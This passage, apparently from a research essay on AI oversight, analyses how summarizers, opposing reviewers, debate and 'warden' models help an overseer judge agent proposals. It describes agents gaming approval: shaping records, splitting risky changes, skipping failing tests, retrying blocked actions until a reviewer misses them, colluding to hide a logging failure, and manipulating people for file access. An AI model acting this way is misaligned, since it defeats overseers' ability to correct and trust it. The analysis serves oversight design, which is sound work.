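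A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. An overseer may therefore do better to investigate a single objection than to let the majority outvote it, though she will face more false alarms.

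Models from different companies are not necessarily independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two such models, with no publicly known connection, that gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. It also reports that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, so this problem may not shrink as models improve.

### Leniency towards a model's own work

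A model may also judge an action more favorably because it appears to have taken that action itself. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten models from three developers. In one task, a model wrote software patches and then rated whether they were correct. The researchers measured how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch is rated higher than a randomly chosen broken one.

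The score was 0.99 when the model saw its patch in a fresh conversation. It fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared as the model's own previous turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. The drop came mostly from the model rating broken patches too highly. In another setting, the bias made a reviewer five times as likely to approve an insecure patch. Letting models reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

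Telling a model that it had written something had little effect by itself. The bias came from the layout of the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. Running the summarizer in a separate session is therefore an easy precaution that appears to work, even if the summarizer uses the same model as the agent. Developers should also test reviewers on actions they have just produced, because a fixed set of examples by other authors can hide the bias. OpenAI's confessions may be vulnerable to this bias too, since the model assesses its own answer in the same conversation.

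*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that much of models' preference for their own answers is justified, because stronger models often give better answers. The harmful part persists mainly on questions that the judge answers badly, and longer reasoning helps reduce it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) compared how a judge votes on its own wrong answers with how it votes on another model's. Only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant under this comparison.

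*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that models favor model-written text in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own. If so, switching the summarizer to a different model would not reduce its bias toward the agent's prose. Removing that prose from the summarizer's input would prevent the bias whichever model is used.

### When the agent can pick its summarizer

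Even accurate summarizers offer little protection if the agent can choose which of their reports the overseer sees. Suppose each summarizer calls a harmful proposal safe 20% of the time, independently of the others. An agent that consults three and shows the overseer only a favorable report gets 49% of its harmful proposals labeled safe, and the overseer's gain falls from 0.46 to 0.11. With four summarizers, 59% of harmful proposals are labeled safe, and the overseer should stop relying on the label.

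Repeated attempts can have the same effect. When Anthropic's reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. If an agent submitted the same overreaching action three times, and the reviewer had an independent 17% chance of missing it each time, the action would have a 43% chance of getting through. The real figure is probably lower, because the reviewer would tend to judge the same action the same way. But if a developer trained the agent on whether its actions got through, the agent could learn which variations the reviewer tends to miss. The overseer should therefore see every report on a proposal, including those on earlier attempts.

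### What pays once wording does not

If the overseer never sees the agent's prose, training on approval shifts from rewarding persuasive prose to rewarding whatever leads to a favorable summary. The agent still controls much of the record and the choice of action.

The record usually contains text the agent wrote, such as code comments, file names and notes attached to each change. A summarizer that reads a comment like "safe cleanup of unused data" is still reading the agent's own description. Anthropic tells its reviewer to judge what a command would really do, so if the agent writes a script and runs it, the reviewer has to evaluate the script. A summarizer could also ignore comments and take its logs from software the agent can't edit. It is harder to stop the agent from shaping the facts themselves, for example by splitting one large change into ten that each look routine, or by not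 running a test that would probably fail.

An approval-seeking agent also gains by choosing actions that look good in a summary. In Ben-Porath and colleagues' efficient benchmark, the observer is as likely to see bad results as good ones, but a summary may leave out an aspect of quality that nobody can measure. Suppose the quality of a software change is the average of its speed and its ease of maintenance, each scored from 0 to 1. The summarizer can measure speed exactly but can't measure ease of maintenance, which the overseer assumes is 0.5. One change scores 0.7 for speed and 0.9 for maintenance, so its true quality is 0.8, but the overseer estimates 0.6 and rejects it. Another scores 1 for speed and 0.2 for maintenance, so its true quality is 0.6, but she estimates 0.75 and approves it. Training on approval would favor the second change, even though both summaries are accurate.

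The same pressure can make a summarizer less reliable over time. Suppose it misses 20% of harmful proposals when the overseer first tests it, because the record doesn't show their harm. If training then shifts the agent towards such proposals until they make up half of the harmful ones, her gain falls from 0.46 to 0.1, although the summarizer hasn't changed. If they make up more than seven in twelve, she should no longer trust the label. She therefore needs to keep investigating a random sample of recent approvals and repeat the original test whenever the developer retrains the agent.

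## Accounts from a reviewer with opposing interests

If training teaches an agent which dangers a neutral summarizer overlooks, the overseer needs a reviewer with an incentive to find them. An opposing reviewer can also describe the agent's proposal to the overseer, but benefits when the overseer rejects it. A developer could create one by rewarding a second model for rejections. This reviewer is as biased as the agent and would warn about every proposal if a warning alone could stop one, so it is useful only for the evidence it can show.

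### Why opposed parties reveal everything

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies parties who can give a decision-maker verifiable information. It finds that if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition between them can reduce or even eliminate the decision-maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic skill. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains that the unsophisticated decision-maker in the 1986 paper learns only what someone shows him and draws no conclusions from silence.

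Suppose the overseer must either approve or reject a proposal, and the agent and the reviewer both hold the full record and can show it to her without effort. The reviewer would show her the rest of the record if she were about to approve a proposal that she would reject with full information, and the agent would do so if she were about to reject one that she would approve. In equilibrium, she therefore never makes the wrong decision. Gentzkow and Kamenica's general condition is that, in every state of the world, some sender wants that state known.

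In the graded example, an agent could win approval for 60% of proposals by proving only that their quality was "at least 0.4", and the overseer gained nothing. An opposing reviewer would prove that the proposals between 0.4 and 0.7 fall short of the overseer's threshold. The overseer would then approve only the best 30% and gain the full 0.045, without announcing a rule or reading skeptically.

### When the reviewer has seen less than the agent

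The argument fails if the only party who wants a fact known doesn't have it. In the two-state example, suppose nobody can prove that a proposal is safe, and the reviewer can prove the harm in only some of the harmful ones. The agent keeps quiet about the rest. The reviewer's silence is then no better evidence of safety than a "safe" label from an imperfect summarizer, and it justifies approval only if the reviewer can prove the harm in at least 5/12 of the harmful proposals.

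An unsophisticated overseer would keep approving even below that rate. The reviewer therefore needs the same files, logs and tools as the agent. It also needs different blind spots, since two similar models may overlook the same danger. In Ben-Porath and colleagues' model, equal access also removes the agent's incentive to propose needless gambles.

### When the overseer can't read everything

Even if the agent and the reviewer both have the full record, the overseer may have time to read only a few lines from each. In the earlier example with ten tests, she learned almost nothing from three passes that the agent chose. Suppose the reviewer can also show her up to three results. It will show failures, and if it shows fewer than three, there were no other failures.

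An overseer who understands this can ignore the agent's passes and reject only when she sees three failures. She would make the same decisions if she saw all ten results, so she gains the same 0.59 per proposal. An overseer who treats the results she sees as a random sample takes three passes and one failure to mean a 73% chance of safety, so she rejects most safe changes and gains only 0.24. That is still better than trusting the agent's three passes alone, which would have lost her 0.43.

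The reviewer can also tell the overseer where to look. In the earlier example, each harmful proposal has a fault in one of two files, and she gains only 0.1 because she can open just one. A reviewer that knows where the fault is and wants a rejection will name the right file. She opens it, rejects if she finds a fault and approves if she doesn't, and her gain rises to 0.7. She doesn't have to trust the reviewer, because she can see whether an accusation is false by opening the file.

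### Facts that both parties want to hide

An agent and a reviewer with opposite views on a proposal may still share other interests. Suppose a log shows that the system recording both models' actions has been failing, and the overseer would suspend them if she knew. If both want to avoid suspension, neither will mention the failure. The same could happen if one developer trained both models and rewarded each for protecting the company's reputation.

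Milgrom and Roberts find that in some settings only competition combined with skepticism is enough. Here, the overseer would have to know that such a log exists, notice that neither party had produced it, and assume the worst. A third party with no stake in either model could also show her the log.

### One investigator or two advocates

The parties in Milgrom and Roberts's model already have their evidence, but a reviewer usually has to search for it. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue in *Advocates* that two biased searchers can be cheaper to motivate than one neutral searcher. As Beniers and colleagues explain, this argument assumes that the decision-maker can base rewards only on the final decision, because evidence is harder to verify.

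Suppose a team must decide whether to raise a server limit, lower it or leave it alone. A search for a reason to raise it takes one unit of effort and succeeds 30% of the time, and so does a search for a reason to lower it. If the team finds a reason for only one change, it makes that change. If it finds reasons for both or neither, it leaves the limit alone.

An investigator who does both searches could earn a reward whenever the limit changes. One search changes the limit 30% of the time, but two change it only 42% of the time, because opposing reasons cancel out. The second search adds 12 percentage points, so the reward has to be 1/0.12, or about 8.3, and the team pays 3.5 on average. If each search succeeded half the time, the second would add nothing, and no reward for changing the limit could make it worthwhile. If the team rewarded leaving the limit alone, the investigator could collect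 the reward without searching.

With two advocates, the team can reward each one when its side wins. Each side wins 21% of the time if both search, so a reward of about 4.8 is enough. The team pays 2 on average, exactly the cost of the two searches. A neutral investigator would cost the same if the team could check the evidence and pay for each genuine finding. Developers can often do this for software, where a program can confirm that a test fails.

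Beniers and colleagues add that having the advocates search one after the other can help. If both search over the same period and one finds something early, the other can at best preserve the status quo. The team then has to pay for that result too, and an advocate might collect the payment without searching. When the second advocate starts after the first has finished, the team can set the second's reward according to what the first found. Searching in turn takes longer or leaves less time for each search.

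Approval already works in this order, since the agent makes its case before anyone objects. The overseer can also save effort by calling in the reviewer only for proposals she would otherwise approve. In the two-state example, the reviewer would examine the 85 proposals that passed the automated test and skip the 15 that failed.

The economist Hyun Song Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an arbitrator who investigates a dispute personally with one who hears from both sides. He finds hearing both sides strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, because when neither side produces convincing evidence, the arbitrator can rule against the side that was more likely to have it.

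In the two-state example, a neutral investigator who learns and reports the truth about half of all proposals is worth 0.35 to the overseer. The table replaces this investigator with an agent that can sometimes prove safety and a reviewer that can sometimes prove harm. In each row, their probabilities of being able to do so average 50%.

| Agent can prove safety | Reviewer can prove harm | Best response if neither shows proof | Overseer's gain |
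|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | Reject | 0.63 |
| 50% | 50% | Reject | 0.35 |
| 37% | 63% | Reject | 0.26 |
| 10% | 90% | Approve | 0.58 |

Two advocates do best when one is much better informed and the overseer knows which. If she doesn't know, she can't tell where to place the burden of proof. In the third row, two advocates do worse than the neutral investigator, so Shin's result doesn't hold for every set of payoffs.

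*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) finds that neither an adversarial nor an inquisitorial procedure is always better. In its model, a court that hears both parties relies on the most favorable evidence from each, while a neutral investigator uses the average of a sample. Suppose ten benchmark runs each equal a change's true quality plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent reports the best run, the reviewer reports the worst, and the overseer takes the midpoint.

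If the noise is symmetric, the two biases cancel for any number of runs, so the overseer doesn't need to know how many there were. With normally distributed noise, the midpoint has a standard deviation of 0.43, compared with 0.32 for the average of all ten runs. But if the noise is equally likely to fall anywhere within a fixed range, the midpoint is the better measure, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

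The biases no longer cancel if the parties do their own runs and one does more than the other. If the agent picks the best of ten and the reviewer the worst of three, the midpoint is about 0.35 too high. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) raises the same concern about trials. It finds that the adversarial procedure delivers any given level of justice at a lower social cost, but that the inquisitorial one may be better because the state controls all the spending on investigation, whereas parties who pay for their own are limited by their wealth. An overseer who uses an opposing reviewer should therefore give it a computing budget equal to the agent's.

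### Competition between misaligned agents

Competition can also defeat an agent that has committed to its best policy for describing proposals. In the two-state example, that policy leaves the overseer exactly 80% confident in each of the 87.5 proposals it calls "safe". If an opposing reviewer adds a test that conclusively clears just one of the safe proposals, the other 86.5 are each only 79.8% likely to be safe, and she rejects them all. The agent would respond by exposing some of the harmful ones to restore her confidence. As long as any proposal remains uncertain, one side can gain by revealing more, so the only equilibrium is full information.

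This works because each side can add any test to what the other has shown. Yachbes and Tardos cite a 2017 paper in which Gentzkow and Kamenica identify conditions under which competing senders reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded.

An overseer might also consult several AI agents whose goals differ from hers in different ways. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which she can do about as well as with one perfectly aligned agent. Her goal must lie close to the convex hull of the agents' goals, meaning some weighted average of their goals must nearly equal hers, apart from a constant. In the paper's example, a doctor consults medical models that are each designed to recommend good treatment but also to favor one company's drugs. If every company has a model, these biases cancel out in the average.

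An approval decision can also meet the condition. Suppose the agent's goal is the overseer's payoff plus 5 whenever she approves, and the reviewer's goal is the overseer's payoff plus 5 whenever she rejects. The agent would prefer that even harmful proposals be approved, since −4 + 5 is positive, and the reviewer would prefer that even safe ones be rejected. But the average of their goals is the overseer's payoff plus 2.5, whether she approves or rejects.

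In their proof, Collina and colleagues consider what would happen if one agent switched to the policy that is best for the user. If that policy lets the user learn her best action, the result is the same whichever agent switches. If she were doing worse than with an aligned agent, the switch would raise her payoff, which would also raise the weighted average of the agents' payoffs. At least one agent would then want to switch, so the original situation couldn't have been an equilibrium.

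In the approval example, an uninformed overseer would reject everything, and the agent would get 0. If the agent revealed the truth, it would get 4.2 per proposal. Under the agent's best policy, 87.5% of its proposals would be approved and the reviewer would get 0.625, which the reviewer could raise to 2.2 by revealing the truth.

If a weighted average of the agent's and reviewer's goals differs from the user's goal by at most ε for every action and outcome, the user loses at most 2ε compared with having an aligned agent. The condition fails if both models favor approval, because no average of their goals can cancel a bias they share. It also fails if the agent cares only about approval and the reviewer only about rejection, because no average of those goals distinguishes safe proposals from harmful ones. In that case, the overseer relies on their direct opposition, as in the contest over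 tests.

To see how often the condition might hold, Collina and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios using one prompt, which stood in for a human's values. They then made 100 imperfectly aligned "AIs" by rephrasing that prompt. The best weighted average of the AIs' judgements matched the original judgements substantially better than any single AI did, and the same pattern appeared with film ratings and opinion polls. The rephrased prompts were all attempts to express the same values, so their errors had a good chance of averaging out. Commercial models that all learned from user approval may instead err in the same direction.

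The main theorem also assumes that the user knows each model's policy and responds to it optimally. Collina and colleagues obtain a similar guarantee for a user who tests all the models and then uses only the best one, which is closer to how companies choose software.

### When another informed party makes things worse

Adding a reviewer can leave the overseer with less information if producing proof takes time or money. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) studies senders who may or may not hold evidence and want to push the receiver's belief up or down. If disclosing evidence takes no time or money, each sender reveals the same evidence as it would alone, so a second sender always helps. But if it does, each reveals less because the other is there, and the receiver can end up worse off overall, even when the two senders want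 opposite things.

In a small example of how this happens, 70% of proposals are safe, as before. Nobody else knows the overseer's threshold, so the chance of approval now equals the probability she assigns to the proposal being safe. The agent can prove safety for 60% of safe proposals, and the reviewer can prove harm for 20% of harmful ones. An approval is worth 1 to the agent, a rejection is worth 1 to the reviewer, and showing proof reduces either one's payoff by 0.47.

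Without the reviewer, there is an equilibrium in which the agent shows proof of safety whenever it can. Silence then lowers the overseer's belief that the proposal is safe to 48%, so proof is worth 0.52 to the agent, more than the agent loses by providing it. With a reviewer who objects whenever possible, silence from both would leave her belief at 54%. Proof is then worth only 0.46 to the agent, so the agent stops providing it. The overseer now gets occasional proof of harm instead of frequent proof of safety. If her threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and her gain is measured as before, the most she can expect to gain falls from 0.278 to 0.261 per proposal. With no information, she would expect 0.245.

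Besides making proof easier to provide, the overseer can penalize concealment. Kartik and colleagues show that when hiding evidence carries a penalty, each sender discloses more if the other is present, and the receiver always benefits from having a second sender.

### A third model that warns the overseer

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model reviewer, or warden, that advises a person during a conversation with a possibly manipulative AI. The warden reads the conversation but not the AI's private reasoning. After each of the AI's messages, the warden can send the person a note that the AI never sees, but it can't block anything. It is instructed to warn only about clear signs of manipulation, so it is closer to a neutral critic than to a party that gains from every rejection.

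In the study, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI's help. They chose a job candidate, a business strategy and an investment fund, and decided how much file access to give a coding agent. In two of the four conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting access to the person's entire home directory. Half of the conditions included a warden, which ran on a weaker model than the manipulative AI. The researchers also simulated 14 scenarios with language models in place of the people.

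| Who made the decision | Manipulation succeeded without a warden | Manipulation succeeded with a warden | Fall in honest AI's success with a warden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65.4% | 30.4% | 8.6 points |
| Language models | 34.7% | 12.3% | 14.8 points |

For people, the warden cut successful manipulation by 39 points in the file-access task, 45 in the investment task and 38 in the strategy task. The 19-point fall in the hiring task was not statistically significant. In that task, the warden too often mistook an honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering.

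These false alarms matter more when manipulation is rare. Based on the figures for people, if missing a manipulation were as bad as spoiling an honest interaction, the warden would help only if more than about 20% of conversations were manipulative. If missing a manipulation were four times as bad, that share would fall to about 6%. The false alarms may do less harm than this assumes, though, because people in the file-access task who heard a needless warning usually offered a safer alternative, such as uploading a single file, instead of refusing to help.

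In the simulations, even a warden no more capable than the model it was protecting cut the success rate of manipulation to 13.5%, while one as capable as the manipulator cut it to 10.8%. Manipulation succeeded 23 points less often when the warden could give reasons than when it could only signal a risk, which suggests that explanations matter. Telling the deciding model to be skeptical also worked fairly well, although several wardens did better. The simulated decision-makers followed the warden's advice far more closely than people did, so these comparisons may not hold for human overseers.

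The warden could see only the conversation. It could notice pressure, inconsistencies or a request for too much access, but it couldn't open a state file and find a danger the agent had left out, as an opposing reviewer with access to the record could.

### Debate

In AI debate, which Irving and co-authors proposed in 2018, two models take turns arguing about a claim and a person picks the winner. Each model's only goal is to win. As Collina and colleagues explain, the hope is that honesty will be the best strategy because refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully. The two-file example has the same logic. The overseer can't examine the whole proposal, but she can settle the one point the models disagree on. This fails if she can't judge that point either, or if both models make the same mistake and so never dispute it.

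Unlike a debater, the target of a warden's criticism cannot reply. A reply could correct a false alarm, such as those in the hiring task, but a persuasive agent could also use it to persuade the overseer to ignore a sound warning. The warden study can't show which effect would be larger, because the manipulative model never saw the warden's notes.

Judging debates by whether the right side won can also miss some of their effects on the overseer. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict doesn't determine which arguments the winner used. For example, an agent might correctly argue that a database change is safe, either by describing the tests it ran or by praising a particular vendor's backup service. Both arguments could be true and win the debate, but the second might also influence which vendor the overseer chooses next month.
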